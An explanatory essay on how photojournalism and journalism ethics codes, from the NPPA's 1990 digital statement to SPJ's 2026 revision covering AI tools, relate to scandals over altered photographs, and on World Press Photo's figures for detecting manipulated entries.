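# How professions wrote their ethics codes after scandals, and what this suggests for AI

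## What is an ethics code, and how can we tell whether one took hold?

An ethics code is a written statement in which a professional body, an employer or a regulator sets out what its members or staff may and may not do. Photojournalism, documentary film and science journalism each have written rules against misleading the public. In the usual account of their origins, someone faked a picture or a scene, the public found out, and the profession wrote a rule. That account combines two claims, that nobody had a rule until a scandal forced one and that people behaved better afterwards, and either could be true without the other. Both claims bear on artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that build it, and the people who make pictures and text with it, are now writing rules of the same kind.

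### Who issues a code, and what they can do about a breach

The penalty for breaking a rule, called a sanction, depends largely on who issued the rule. An employer can dismiss a photographer, an annual news photography contest such as World Press Photo can disqualify an entry, and a regulator with legal powers, such as Ofcom in British broadcasting, can fine a company. A membership association has much less power. At most it can expel a member, who may carry on working. Companies also make promises directly to the public. A promise that no law obliges a company to make or keep is called a voluntary commitment, and the main sanction for breaking one is embarrassment.

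Medicine and law work differently, because a doctor or lawyer needs a licence and can lose it. *Codes of Ethics*, a chapter in a University of Arkansas textbook, notes that in the United States lawyers must pass a bar exam and certified public accountants must take exams and keep up their training, while journalists don't have to pass anything. Journalists don't need a licence because the First Amendment to the US constitution guarantees free speech. The Supreme Court extended this protection to films in 1952, and documentary directors don't need a licence either.

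A licence would also require somebody to decide who is a journalist, and the public has no settled view on that. Pew Research Center reported in its newsletter, *The Briefing*, that 46% of US adults said they get their news mostly from people they consider journalists. Another 32% said they get it about equally from journalists and others.

The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association with between four and five thousand members, publishes what is probably the country's most cited journalism code but does not enforce it. SPJ's *Ethics Answers* explains that the society has no mechanism for investigating complaints or disciplining its own members, "much less other journalists". SPJ prefers that colleagues and the public criticise bad work openly, which it considers a better remedy than "quasi-judicial proceedings". It also says in a position paper that the First Amendment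 rules out legal enforcement. That is correct, but the amendment restrains governments, not private societies, so SPJ could still expel members who break its code. It has chosen not to out of concern for the independence of the press.

Employers can still enforce the SPJ code. In *Updating an Unenforceable Ethics Code in a Skeptical Age* (2026), from New York University's Ethics and Journalism Initiative, Stephen Adler argues for keeping an unenforceable code. Adler founded the Initiative and sat on SPJ's latest revision committee. Adler concedes that most major news organisations have their own codes, but says many hundreds of newsrooms, often small ones, have adopted or adapted SPJ's. If such a newsroom makes the code a condition of employment, it can fire a reporter for breaking a rule that SPJ wrote, without SPJ's involvement.

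### How SPJ rewrote its code in 2026

The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) began in 1909 as a student society called Sigma Delta Chi. According to *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the society borrowed its first code from the American Society of Newspaper Editors in 1926 and wrote its own in the 1970s. It revised that code in 1984, 1987, 1996 and 2014. The text is short enough to fit on a poster, and the latest rewrite kept its four headings: "Seek Truth and Report It", "Minimize Harm", "Act Independently", and "Be Accountable and Transparent".

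AI was the first reason for reopening the ethics code of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ). Chris Roberts, the committee's vice chair, told the Associated Press that members had been thinking about how news organisations use and sometimes misuse the technology (Noveck, 2026, *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*). He also pointed to public distrust, politicians who attack the press, and the third of journalists who do not work for a traditional news organisation. SPJ had already responded to repeated questions about AI on its ethics hotline by attaching links with guidance and recent examples to the 2014 code, without changing its wording.

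The formal process took about a year. SPJ's president, Chris Vaccaro, appointed Dan Axelrod to chair the ethics committee in October 2025, and on 14 November the board voted to authorise a review (SPJ Phoenix, *SPJ to review its nearly 100-year-old Code of Ethics*, 2025). Axelrod and Roberts put together a committee of sixteen journalists, teachers and ethics scholars. It met monthly, and subcommittees worked on separate parts of the text.

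The committee also ran parallel surveys of 361 journalists and 367 news consumers. Lynn Walsh, the committee member who led them, reported the results in Trusting News' *Listen to what the public says about journalism ethics*. Almost 70% of the consumers said that in the past year they had come across journalism they thought unethical or misleading, and at least 80% of respondents would consider it unethical for a journalist not to disclose using AI. Neither sample was nationally representative.

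Most of the drafting happened over one weekend in mid-June, in a coworking space in Indianapolis. About a dozen committee members, SPJ executives and staff spent thirteen and a half hours arguing about "every punctuation mark, every article, every clause", as Axelrod told CJR. Their text was 967 words long, 73 more than the 2014 code.

One argument was over the code's line urging journalists to "give voice to the voiceless", which dated from 1996. At a public session in April, Eric Deggans, a media critic at the broadcaster NPR, objected that these people do have voices, but others ignore them. He proposed "marginalized" instead. Jackie Padilla, a broadcast journalist, disliked both words, and asked who journalists were to decide which groups are marginalized. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative recorded the exchange in *Should Current Events Affect America's Most Influential Journalism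 Ethics Code?* (2026). The August draft's wording is "Counter the unfair marginalization of those with less power", which adapts Deggans's word to describe an act instead of a group.

The drafters chose not to use the term "AI". The 2014 code had the line "Remember that neither speed nor format excuses inaccuracy". In the August draft this became "Remember that speed, technology or medium do not excuse inaccuracy or unfairness", followed by a sentence making journalists responsible for their work whatever tools they use. Roberts described the aim as "platform-agnostic". The 2014 drafters had likewise avoided mentioning social media so that the text would not become dated.

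The August draft also did not ban using AI to research, outline or write articles, although CJR noted that unions and some newsrooms were pressing for such limits. Broad wording like the draft's lasts longer, but it makes breaches harder to identify. Two editors can agree that a magazine printed an AI-generated photograph and still disagree about whether anyone failed to take responsibility for it.

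SPJ published the draft on 10 August and invited comments. Axelrod stressed that the text would change somewhat before the vote, so the final wording may differ from the August draft. The board endorsed the revisions on 25 September, and in early October 93% of the members who voted at the annual convention approved them. SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026) gives these figures and lists "artificial intelligence and machine-generated content" among the subjects addressed by the revisions, which leave the code voluntary.

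Some people close to the process doubt how far the code will reach. Liz Kelly Nelson, who runs an organisation for independent "creator" journalists, grew up with codes based on SPJ's but told CJR that she was no longer sure how relevant the code was. Kevin Smith of Ohio University, who has worked on three revisions, said the effort had at times "felt like spitting into the ocean", though he kept working on it.

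### Five ways to alter or arrange what an audience sees

Arguments about faked pictures and scenes often go wrong because people use one word for several acts. Suppose a river floods a town, and a photographer, a film crew and a science reporter all arrive.

**Manipulation** is a change to a picture, recording or report that misleads the audience about what happened or was found. It is the broadest of the terms and covers words as well as images. It would be manipulation for the science reporter to write that scientists have proved that warmer winters caused the flood, when the study links the two with wide margins of error.

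**Content alteration** means adding, removing or moving things within a photograph. For example, a photographer might erase a rescue boat from the corner of an otherwise fine picture of a woman stranded on a roof.

**Toning** means changing the colour, contrast or brightness of a photograph without adding or removing objects. Few people would object if a photographer brightened a shadow so that readers could see a woman's face. If the photographer darkens an overcast afternoon until it looks like a midnight storm, the toning has become manipulation, though it is hard to say exactly at what point.

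**Staging** means arranging or directing a scene and then presenting it as if it had happened unprompted. For example, a film crew might arrive after a family has reached dry land, ask them to wade back in and come out again, and broadcast the result as their escape.

**Reconstruction**, or reenactment, is a scene acted out to show a past event. The crew hires actors to play the engineers who watched the dam fail. Unless a caption explains this, viewers may take the actors for the engineers, and the scene misleads in much the same way as staging does.

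These acts also differ in how easy they are to detect. An editor who suspects content alteration can ask for the original file, the image as the camera recorded it, and look for the boat. The same file shows how much the photographer changed the toning, though the editor must still judge whether it was too much. The file can't reveal staging, because the family did wade out of the water in front of the camera. The editor has to learn that from someone who was there. Generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned in training, adds another difficulty because a wholly generated picture has no camera original to compare it with.

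The 2014 text, posted online as SPJ's *Code* (2024), covers all of this in two sentences: "Never deliberately distort facts or context, including visual information" and "Clearly label illustrations and re-enactments". It does not name toning or content alteration, so for those a photographer would turn to a specialist code, such as the National Press Photographers Association's.

### Two tests

Testing whether scandals produced the rules requires a definition that some rules could fail to meet. A rule counts as reactive here if no equivalent rule existed before the controversy and the drafters cite the controversy or clearly respond to it. Dates alone are not enough, because a newspaper that bans composite photographs a month after a rival's scandal may be repeating a rule from its own ten-year-old handbook, or may have started work on the ban before the scandal. An advance rule is one that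 the drafters wrote before any public controversy over the conduct it covers.

"Equivalent" is hard to apply. Journalism codes have long required accuracy, and if that requirement is read broadly enough to forbid every fake ever made, no rule would ever count as reactive. A fairer test is whether a working journalist could have read the old text before the controversy and known that it forbade the act. SPJ's 2014 sentence about distorting visual information plainly covers an AI-generated flood picture that a newspaper passes off as real. It is much less help to a reporter who has a chatbot draft a story from genuine interview notes and wonders whether to mention it.

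SPJ's 2026 revision is an awkward first case because it fits neither definition cleanly. It is best described as a response to a technology. In their public explanations, its drafters did not attribute the AI wording to any one scandal, and the older code already covered much of what the new wording addresses. Smith told the April session that infomercials featuring journalists had helped prompt the 1990s revision, and that social media had helped prompt the one in the 2010s. Smith said of AI, "We need to get in front of this." Roberts, however, was already talking about misuse, so the conduct was already somewhat controversial when the rules were written.

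The other test concerns effects. A rule has taken hold if people know it, if somebody finds and punishes breaches, and if practice changes.

Knowledge of a code is the easiest part to check, through surveys, staff handbooks and teaching. SPJ's code is fairly well known. Hundreds of newsrooms use some version of it, and Deggans teaches it in two university courses. Deggans also told Noveck that more working journalists should look at it, though this is only one well-placed person's impression. Enforcement can also be checked, through records of dismissals, disqualifications and fines. SPJ has no such records because it hears no complaints, and any that exist would be held by the employers who adopted its code.

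Change in practice is the hardest to show. People who break a rule against deception try to hide it, so the known cases are an unknown share of the total. If a photography contest disqualifies more entrants after tightening its rules, photographers may be cheating more, or the judges may have started asking for original files. If it disqualifies fewer, the rule may have worked, or photographers may have become better at hiding their cheating. Usually nobody measured the conduct before the rule existed, so there is no baseline. Cameras, editing software and the number of staff left to check the work also change in the same years, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate.

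Asking people does not solve this problem. Researchers often study a code's effects by asking professionals about their own conduct, but a photographer who has just learned that a practice is forbidden has a new reason to deny it. Asking the audience has a different drawback, because readers cannot normally see that a boat has been removed from the corner of a picture. The consumers in Walsh's survey complained mostly of bias, inaccurate or incomplete information and sensational headlines. Better evidence would come from comparing published photographs with their original files, before and after a rule, at newspapers that adopted it and at others that did not. But the photographers and their employers hold those files, and those with something to hide have little reason to share them.

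## Did altered magazine covers produce photojournalism's rules?

One of the best-known altered news pictures is the police photograph of O.J. Simpson that TIME magazine darkened for its June 1994 cover. The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), an American society, had already approved a statement against deceptive digital alteration in November 1990, so the TIME cover did not prompt photographers to write their rules. If any cover prompted that statement, it was one altered in the 1980s.

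### The moved pyramids and other covers of the 1980s

National Geographic's February 1982 cover showed a camel train in front of the pyramids at Giza. Gordon Gahan had taken the picture horizontally, so the staff moved one pyramid closer to its neighbour to fit the vertical cover. They used a Scitex, a computer system that turned scanned photographs into data for page layout. Gahan complained when he saw the issue, according to the Bronx Documentary Center. The same year, the magazine altered a cover for a story on Poland by combining a man's expression from one frame with a full view of his hat from another. *Ethics in Photojournalism* (Bersak, 2006) quotes the ethicist Paul Lester's complaint that neither cover came with a note to readers.

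Publishers bought this equipment to save money, not to fake pictures. Lasica (1989), in *Photographs that lie*, put the price of a system at between $300,000 and $2 million. The systems let staff lay out pages and send them by satellite to distant printing plants without making photographic prints. But once a picture was in the machine, an editor who disliked a soft-drink can in the foreground could ask the operator to remove it.

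Many magazines altered their covers. Brand, Kelly and Kinney collected examples for the July 1985 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, and some of the magazines had been open about it. In March 1981 *World Tennis* showed Björn Borg and John McEnroe back to back as eighteenth-century duellists, and its editor explained inside that the two men had posed in separate places, three days apart. *Popular Science* pasted an aeroplane from one photograph onto the background of another for its December 1983 cover and told readers how. In April 1983 a technician at the plant printing the *New York Times Magazine* filled a gap in a hillside with shrubbery, and the paper said it noticed only later. Lasica reported that in 1985 *Rolling Stone*'s editor, Jann Wenner, who opposed handguns, had the computer operator erase a pistol and holster from a cover portrait of the actor Don Johnson.

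National Geographic's editor, Wilbur Garrett, at first defended moving the pyramids. He told the *New York Times* in 1984 that the effect was as if the photographer had moved a few feet to one side. In a February 1985 letter to a reader, which Brand and colleagues printed, he added that the staff had done it only because they could not crop the cover, and that they would not have needed to do it inside the magazine. He also asked how far a telephoto lens moves the pyramids, and whether the camels had been there naturally.

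Garrett had a point about lenses, since a long lens makes distant objects look closer together than they do to the eye, and nobody calls the result a fake. But a photographer who steps sideways shifts everything in the frame, especially the nearby camels, whereas the Scitex operator moved only one pyramid.

His own staff disagreed about it. Jan Adkins, the associate art director, told Brand that altering the content of photographs was "the death of great photography", though he accepted adjustments to contrast, glare and warmth. In 1989 Adkins told Lasica that the magazine would never again use the Scitex to move a wonder of the world. According to *Distorted Picture* (Ricchiardi, 2007), Tom Kennedy, the magazine's director of photography from 1987 to 1997, called the cover a mistake and banned moving things in a picture merely for graphic effect. Goldberg (2016), writing as the magazine's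 editor in *How We Spot Altered Pictures*, went further, saying that the "firestorm" had been deserved and that it was "never OK to alter a photo". By then the magazine required photographers on assignment to hand in their raw files, the data straight from the camera's sensor.

The usual account seems roughly right for *National Geographic*, which altered a cover, received complaints, and adopted a rule. The *Asbury Park Press* in New Jersey is an even clearer case. An editor there removed a man from the middle of a news photograph and filled the space with a copied piece of wall. Lasica reports that the incident prompted the paper to ban electronic tampering with news photographs. But each rule bound only the staff of one publication, and a rule for the whole profession could have come about differently.

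### Why the NPPA wrote its statement in 1990

The NPPA approved its statement in November 1990, revised it in July 1991 and added it to its bylaws in June 1995, according to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*. The fullest surviving version is the National Press Photographers Association's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation*. In it, the drafters say that "emerging electronic technologies" pose new challenges to the integrity of photographs, because an operator can now change a picture in a way that is "virtually undetectable". For this reason they "reaffirm the basis of our ethics", and they do not name any magazine or incident.

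The Associated Press (AP) gave the same reason in the same year. As the agency moved to digital processing, its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, issued a policy memo, reproduced in Nieman Reports. It contains the line "The questions may be new, but the answers all come from old values", and it does not mention a cover either. In *So Long, John* (News Photographer, 2014), the chair of the NPPA's ethics committee also described 1990 as the year photography turned from film to digital, with consequences for photographers' integrity.

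Still, it would be odd if the covers had played no part. In 1989 Michael Morse of the NPPA told Lasica that people had no idea how much alteration was going on, and his examples were the magazines *Redbook*, *Mademoiselle* and *Sports Illustrated*. The covers had shown people what the new equipment could do, and it's hard to separate worry about the equipment from worry about its best-known uses. I would conclude that both the covers and the equipment led to the rules, except that the drafters consistently named only the equipment.

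The NPPA statement was mainly a response to a technology, like the Society of Professional Journalists' 2026 revision, and it restated an old prohibition for a new tool. Even if its drafter had the pyramids in mind, it was not a reactive rule in the sense used here, because equivalent rules already existed. Lasica found in 1989 that most newspapers forbade retouching news photographs and that faking one was grounds for dismissal. The statement was not an advance rule either, since people had been arguing about altered covers for years.

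### What the rules took over from the darkroom

The NPPA's drafters condemned any change to a picture's content that would mislead its audience and called altering editorial content "in any degree" a breach. They did not list the adjustments a photographer may make, but pointed to the profession's existing guidelines for fair and accurate reporting.

Alabiso's memo at AP was more practical. It banned any change to the content of a photograph but allowed staff to crop it, tone it in black and white, dodge and burn, and remove dust spots and scratches. In a darkroom, dodging gives parts of a print less light to make them paler, and burning gives them more light to make them darker. Staff were to keep colour adjustments minimal and tell readers in the caption if the colour was abnormal. In effect, AP let its staff do on a computer whatever news photographers had already accepted in a darkroom.

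Editors disagreed about some of these inherited practices. Boyle (1992) reported in *Standards for Photography's Cutting Edge* that a New York University committee proposed labels for altered pictures in 1992, but exempted dodging, burning, cropping and even "flopping", or printing a negative back to front. The *New York Times*'s guidelines, which Bersak quotes, forbid reversing people or objects.

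AP has applied its ban on changing content quite literally. In January 2014 it learned that Narciso Contreras, who had shared in a Pulitzer Prize for the agency's coverage of Syria, had erased a colleague's video camera from the corner of a picture of a rebel fighter. Although the camera arguably had no bearing on what the picture meant, AP cut ties with him and removed all his photographs from its public archive. Some critics thought this response too harsh, according to the Canadian Journalism Foundation. But so strict a rule has the advantage that editors can check whether a picture's content was changed without having to argue about whether the change affected its meaning.

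The limits of toning are less definite. In August 2003 the *Charlotte Observer* suspended Patrick Schneider for three days over excessive adjustments in Photoshop. The state's press photographers' association took back his awards after finding that parking lots, fences and people had disappeared from his pictures. Schneider replied that he was using tools "that for decades have been used in the darkroom", only more precisely. Three years later the paper fired him for turning a brownish-grey sky deep red behind a firefighter on a ladder. Santiago Lyon, AP's director of photography, who was revising the agency's standards at about that time, asked Ricchiardi how anyone could define in words the correct use of lighter and darker tones.

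Nobody seems to have defined how much processing is too much. For *The Integrity of the Image*, a report for the contest organisation World Press Photo, Campbell (2014) gathered answers from 45 photo editors and other professionals in 15 countries. They agreed that "minor" toning was acceptable and "excessive" toning was not, but none could say where the boundary lay. Goldberg mentions a photograph that National Geographic published after a contest had rejected it as overprocessed, and she leaves open who was right.

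Campbell also objects to the comparison with darkrooms altogether, partly because a skilled printer could fake almost anything there. He is right about what printers could do. In the 1920s the *Evening Graphic* in New York assembled a courtroom scene from twenty separate pictures and put it on its front page. But AP permitted only a short list of darkroom techniques that editors already considered honest.

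His other, more serious reason is that a digital camera records data that software must turn into a picture, so an editor has no untouched original image for comparison. This matters a good deal for colour, because the software has to choose a rendering, but much less for content, because the raw data still show whether a boat or a video camera was in front of the lens.

The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) has since rewritten its general code. An older version, the *Code of Ethics*, bans deceptive alteration "electronically or in the darkroom", but only "in documentary photojournalism", so one could argue that an illustrated cover falls outside it. Poynter (2002) was still quoting that version, but the NPPA had replaced it by August 2006, when Bersak reproduced the code. The newer code bars photographers from manipulating images, or adding or altering sound, in any way that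 "can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects". A photographer can break that rule without intending to deceive anyone. The newer code also says photographers should resist staged photo opportunities and should not intentionally alter events.

The wording became looser in one respect. The copy of the digital statement that Bersak printed alongside the code has an ellipsis in place of the earlier phrase "of a photograph, in any degree".

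The penalties are modest. Five active members must sign a complaint against a colleague, and a committee hears it. If a majority finds the charge proved, the NPPA expels the member, who can appeal to the board.

### TIME's Simpson cover

The Los Angeles police released Simpson's mug shot at two in the morning, New York time, on Saturday 18 June 1994, when TIME was about to choose its cover. The managing editor, James Gaines, described that night in TIME's *To Our Readers* (1994). He already had a painting of Simpson and plenty of photographs, but he also asked Matt Mahurin, an artist who had made several TIME covers, to produce a portrait based on the mug shot within a few hours. Gaines thought the result had turned a harsh record into "an icon of tragedy", and he chose it for the issue of 27 June.

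Mahurin had darkened Simpson's face and stubble and shrunk the police identification number. Readers might never have noticed, but *Newsweek* ran the same photograph unaltered, and the two sat side by side on newsstands. Black journalists and civil rights leaders accused TIME of making a Black defendant look more sinister and guilty before his trial. Others objected to any alteration of a news photograph. TIME quietly replaced the newsstand edition with one carrying the unaltered picture, according to the Bronx Documentary Center's *OJ*.

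In the next issue Gaines denied any racial intent and said he deeply regretted any offence. "I have never been so wrong about how one would be received", he wrote of the cover. He was admitting that he had misjudged readers' reactions, more than that the alteration was wrong. TIME's spokeswoman, Nancy Kearney, had responded similarly in The Moscow Times, saying that the magazine had used the police photograph as "a basis for the illustration".

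"Illustration" could serve as a defence because newsrooms distinguish documentary photographs, which readers take as records of events, from photo-illustrations, which artists construct to convey an idea. A fashion editor can retouch a studio shot because nobody mistakes it for news. Magazine covers are often photo-illustrations, since they have to sell the issue as well as report. TIME could therefore firmly oppose altering news photographs and still publish Mahurin's portrait. In 1985 its chief of operations had told Kelly that "Time does not mess with or doctor photographs", and that this was standing policy from above, with no written guidelines.

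The defence fails badly here because it depends on readers recognising an illustration. Mahurin started with a police photograph, which is about as documentary as a picture can be, and his version still looked like a photograph. A credit on an inside page doesn't help much; Morse had asked "who checks?" about such covers in 1992.

It is hard to find a rule that the Simpson cover produced. The NPPA put its statement into its bylaws a year later, but I know of no explanation from the drafters that connects the two, and the prohibition was already old. The cover became a teaching example instead. EBSCO's *Time Magazine Cover Uses Altered O. J. Simpson Photo* (2022) recounts that John Long used it in a 1999 ethics guide for the NPPA. TIME kept altering covers and crediting the changes inside. A March 2007 cover showed Ronald Reagan weeping, with the credit "Tear by Tim O'Brien".

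*Newsweek* did change its policy, but because of one of its own covers. In March 2005 it put Martha Stewart's head on a model's body and explained this only inside the magazine. Afterwards it began printing the credit for any photo-illustration on the cover itself. But Long told Ricchiardi that no caption could make up for "a visual lie".

### Altered photographs from two wars

On 31 March 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page photograph by Brian Walski of a British soldier near Basra directing Iraqi civilians to take cover. Walski had combined two frames taken seconds apart, one in which the soldier was gesturing and another in which a man carrying a child stood in a better position. An employee of the *Hartford Courant*, which had also printed the picture, noticed that several people in the background appeared twice. The *Times* dismissed Walski by satellite phone on 1 April and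 found no other altered pictures in his work.

Some photographers thought this was unfair. Pedro Meyer argued that newspapers let writers polish their sentences, so a photographer should be free to improve a picture as long as the information stays the same. Frank Van Riper of the *Washington Post* answered that a news photograph is like a direct quotation, which no honest reporter would alter. Van Riper's comparison is better, because Walski's picture showed a soldier and a father in positions they had never occupied at the same moment, as if a reporter had joined half of one answer to half of another.

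The dismissal enforced an existing rule and apparently did not lead to a new one. Colin Crawford, who ran photography at the *Times*, told Ricchiardi four years later that the paper had already had a solid system. He talked about making sure that staff understood its ethics. Larry Gross, a scholar of image ethics, thought severe penalties served another purpose, which was to reassure the public. He called them "show trials" in The Christian Science Monitor's *Seeing is no longer believing*.

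AP's photo policy predates Walski's dismissal, although it can look like a reaction because the journalism institute Poynter posted it online less than six months later, in September 2003. Consumer Reports' *Photo Manipulation Policies* (2013), which collects the policies Poynter had gathered, shows that AP was reissuing its statement from 1990.

Reuters had its own case in August 2006, during the war between Israel and Hezbollah. Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelancer, darkened and copied plumes of smoke in a photograph of Beirut to make the bombing look worse. In another picture, he made an Israeli jet that had dropped a single flare appear to be firing several missiles. Conservative American bloggers exposed both. As in Walski's case, the editors who first published the pictures had missed the changes.

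Reuters dropped Hajj and withdrew all 920 of his pictures, according to The Blog Herald's *The Photoshop scandal that forced news organizations to define authenticity*. Its global picture editor, Tom Szlukovenyi, called the ban on doctoring a "strict and unalterable policy" and said the agency constantly reminded its photographers of it, so the ban came before the scandal. The guidelines Reuters issued afterwards still let photographers use editing software to adjust tone, crop and make basic colour corrections, but not to add or remove things. Campbell lists a guide to standards, Photoshop and captions that was in the agency's handbook by 2014.

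Hajj's case therefore fits the usual account better than Walski's, but only in part. The scandal led Reuters to spell out what its photographers could do with a program they were already using. But Reuters already knew that faking smoke was wrong, and its distinction between toning and changing content was one AP had drawn sixteen years earlier.

### Generated pictures, and pictures from the White House

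The older bans on altering the content of a photograph don't strictly apply to a wholly generated picture, because there was never a photograph. Rules with broader wording can cover it. AP's memo requires that its pictures "always tell the truth", and under the *New York Times*'s guidelines any image that purports to show reality "must be genuine in every way". An editor could reject a generated flood scene under either rule, although the drafters were thinking about scanners and Photoshop. The NPPA's 2006 code calls for accurate representation of subjects, which has much the same effect.

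News agencies can also hold outsiders to their standards, because they decide which pictures to distribute. In March 2024 AP concluded that someone had manipulated a family photograph from the Princess of Wales in a way that "did not meet AP's photo standards", as the University of Virginia reported. The clue was one child's misaligned hand. The princess apologised and said that, like many amateurs, she sometimes experimented with editing.

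A government can publish its own pictures without a news agency's approval. In January 2026 federal officers arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong and two others over a protest that disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph in which Armstrong looked composed. Half an hour later the official White House account on X posted a version in which she was crying.

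PetaPixel's *NPPA ‘Emphatically Opposes’ White House’s Manipulation of Journalistic Images* includes the NPPA's protest that such changes mislead the public and weaken trust in all visual media, "especially when distributed by official government channels". Kaelan Dorr, the White House's deputy communications director, called the picture a "meme". His defence resembles TIME's defence of the Simpson cover and has the same weakness, because the altered picture looked like an ordinary photograph of an arrest. But TIME answered to readers and fellow journalists, and it withdrew its cover. The NPPA could not discipline the White House, which had never agreed to its code.

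The same government's Defense Department had written rules in December 1994, when Deputy Secretary John Deutch issued guidelines on digital manipulation of the department's own images, according to the NUJ London Freelance Branch. The department wanted to protect its credibility and feared that commanders would make decisions based on altered pictures.

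## Did photographers follow the rules?

Newspapers and agencies had banned altered news pictures for decades before anyone systematically checked whether photographers obeyed. The best measurements come from the World Press Photo contest in Amsterdam, where analysts have compared leading entries with the original files since 2014. In the five contests with the most detailed figures, the organisers and juries excluded between 15% and 27% of the entries examined, and the share did not steadily fall. This does not mean that a fifth of news pictures are faked.

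### How the contest's rules grew

The World Press Photo contest introduced its first entry rule on manipulation in 2009, according to the organization's *Why manipulation matters*. The National Press Photographers Association and the Associated Press had written theirs nineteen years earlier. At first the contest relied on other people's standards. As late as 2015 it allowed only retouching that met "currently accepted standards in the industry", and the jury decided what those were.

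A dispute over a winning picture in 2013 led the organisers of the World Press Photo contest to tighten their rules on processing, according to British Journal of Photography's *Eight percent of final World Press Photo entries were manipulated and disqualified*. From 2014 they also required photographers who reached the later rounds to submit their original files. They disqualified 8% of the final entries that year, and David Guttenfelder, a photographer on the jury, said the number had surprised and disappointed him.

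The next year was worse. The 2015 jury rejected 20% of the entries in the penultimate round, and the sports jury had so few left that it awarded two story prizes instead of three, TIME reported. World Press Photo spent the rest of 2015 consulting photographers and editors in several countries, then rewrote the rules for 2016.

The new text no longer referred to industry standards. It forbade "adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people and/or objects", except for cropping and cleaning up dust and scratches. Photographers could still adjust colour or convert a picture to black and white, but they could not shift the hues far from the original, or darken or lighten an area so much that people or objects in the background disappeared. The organisers also made videos showing what they would reject.

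The disputes led the contest to check entries, but the ban on altering content came before them. The profession had long had that ban, and the contest had adopted it four years before the 2013 winner. The limits on toning come closer to being a response to the disputes, because before 2016 entrants had only the "accepted standards" to follow.

### How the check works

Photographers entered 57,376 images in the 2026 contest, according to PetaPixel's *Over 70 Powerful Winners From the 2026 World Press Photo Contest* (2026). That is too many to compare with their originals, so staff first check for wrong dates, multiple exposures and panoramas stitched from several frames. In 2016 this stage removed 451 pictures, for reasons ranging from duplicate uploads to fabricated dates.

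Six regional juries then narrow the field over three rounds. Under World Press Photo's *Judging Procedures 2026 Contest*, each region sends 50 to 62 entries to a global jury, or 300 to 372 in all. The global jury cuts these to eight or nine per category in each region, leaving 144 to 162.

Meanwhile the organisers ask for the original files and eliminate any entrant who sends none. A photographer can send a raw file. Anyone who has only a JPEG, the compressed format most cameras can produce, must send at least seven consecutive frames, with the entered picture in the middle. The extra frames presumably make forgery harder, since a cheat would have to alter all of them consistently. World Press Photo's *Verification process* sets similar requirements for phones and film.

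Two independent analysts load the entry and the original into Photoshop as separate layers, line them up and switch between them. World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?* describes how they use the program's blending modes to make any differences visible. They also compare histograms, which graph how many pixels a picture has at each level of brightness, to see whether darkening or lightening has removed detail. If a background has gone black, they can brighten the original to see what was there.

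The organisers themselves exclude an entry if someone has added, moved or removed an object. If the problem is toning, the global jury looks at the pictures and votes, and in 2016 exclusion required five votes out of seven.

### What the analysts found

The table shows how many entries the analysts compared with original files and how many the contest then excluded. The figures for 2015 and 2016 come from World Press Photo's *The 2016 Photo Contest* (2016), those in the next two rows from World Press Photo (2017) and its *Technical Report 2018 Photo Contest* (2018), and those in the last row from its *Technical Report 2024 Contest* (2024). The table uses "content alteration" for what the organisers call "cloning", which strictly means copying one part of a picture over another, usually to hide something.

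| Contest | Entries examined | Excluded for content alteration | Excluded for toning | Total excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 12 (12.0%) | 8 (8.0%) | 20.0% |
| 2016 | 174 | 7 (4.0%) | 22 (12.6%) | 16.7% |
| 2017 | 169 | 14 (8.3%) | 16 (9.5%) | 17.8% |
| 2018 | 159 | 20 (12.6%) | 4 (2.5%) | 15.1% |
| 2024 | 141 | 9 (6.4%) | 29 (20.6%) | 27.0% |

Two of these rows are less certain than they look. In February 2015 the organisers told iMediaEthics that they had requested files for 92 entries and that the jury had ruled out 20, or 22% (*World Press Photo Entries*, 2015). A year later they gave the number analysed as 100.

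For 2016 the organisers listed 22 exclusions for obscuring parts of a picture "and four" for changes in hue. If those four were additional entries, the total was 33, or 19.0%, barely better than in 2015. TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year's Photojournalism Contest* (2016) counted 29 and reported a fall from 20% to 16%. Even that fall is small enough that it could be due to chance.

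The 2024 exclusion rates should be calculated from the 141 entries the analysts reviewed, not the 380 from which the organisers requested files. Dividing by 380 gives lower rates, 2.4% for content alteration and 7.6% for toning, but it counts the 239 unreviewed entries as clean.

No comparable percentage can be calculated for 2020, because World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2020 Photo Contest* (2020) counts photographers instead of entries and does not give the number reviewed. The organisers requested files from 341 entries, then excluded 27 photographers for content alteration and six for toning. The 2024 report lists no reports for 2022 or 2023, and the organisers seem not to have published one for 2025 or 2026.

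### Why the figures do not show a trend

Content alteration fell from 12% to 4% between 2015 and 2016, just after the organisers rewrote the rules and released their videos. This is the best evidence in the series that a rule changed what photographers did, and the fall is probably too large to be luck. But by 2018 the share was back above 12%, though the rule had not changed.

In 2016 and 2017, photographers had 36 hours to explain themselves before the jury confirmed an exclusion. From 2018, the organisers excluded clear cases of cloning without asking for an explanation. They also began requesting files earlier in the judging, which gave entrants more time to withdraw. One entrant did so after admitting to processing problems.

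The toning figures vary even more, falling from 12.6% in 2016 to 2.5% in 2018 and rising to 20.6% in 2024. The juries are a more likely explanation than the photographers, who probably didn't become restrained within two years and then stop. Jury members change, and they decide which adjustments go too far. The organisers said in both 2016 and 2017 that juries were becoming stricter about colour. By 2020 the organisers had also reworded the rule to prohibit only changes that "significantly" altered content, and left the jury to decide what was significant.

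The contest changed too. The number of photographers entering fell from 5,775 in 2016 to 3,851 in 2024. In 2022 the organisers introduced the regional juries, partly to attract more entrants from Africa, South America and Southeast Asia. A different group of photographers, with different training and customers, may well process their pictures differently.

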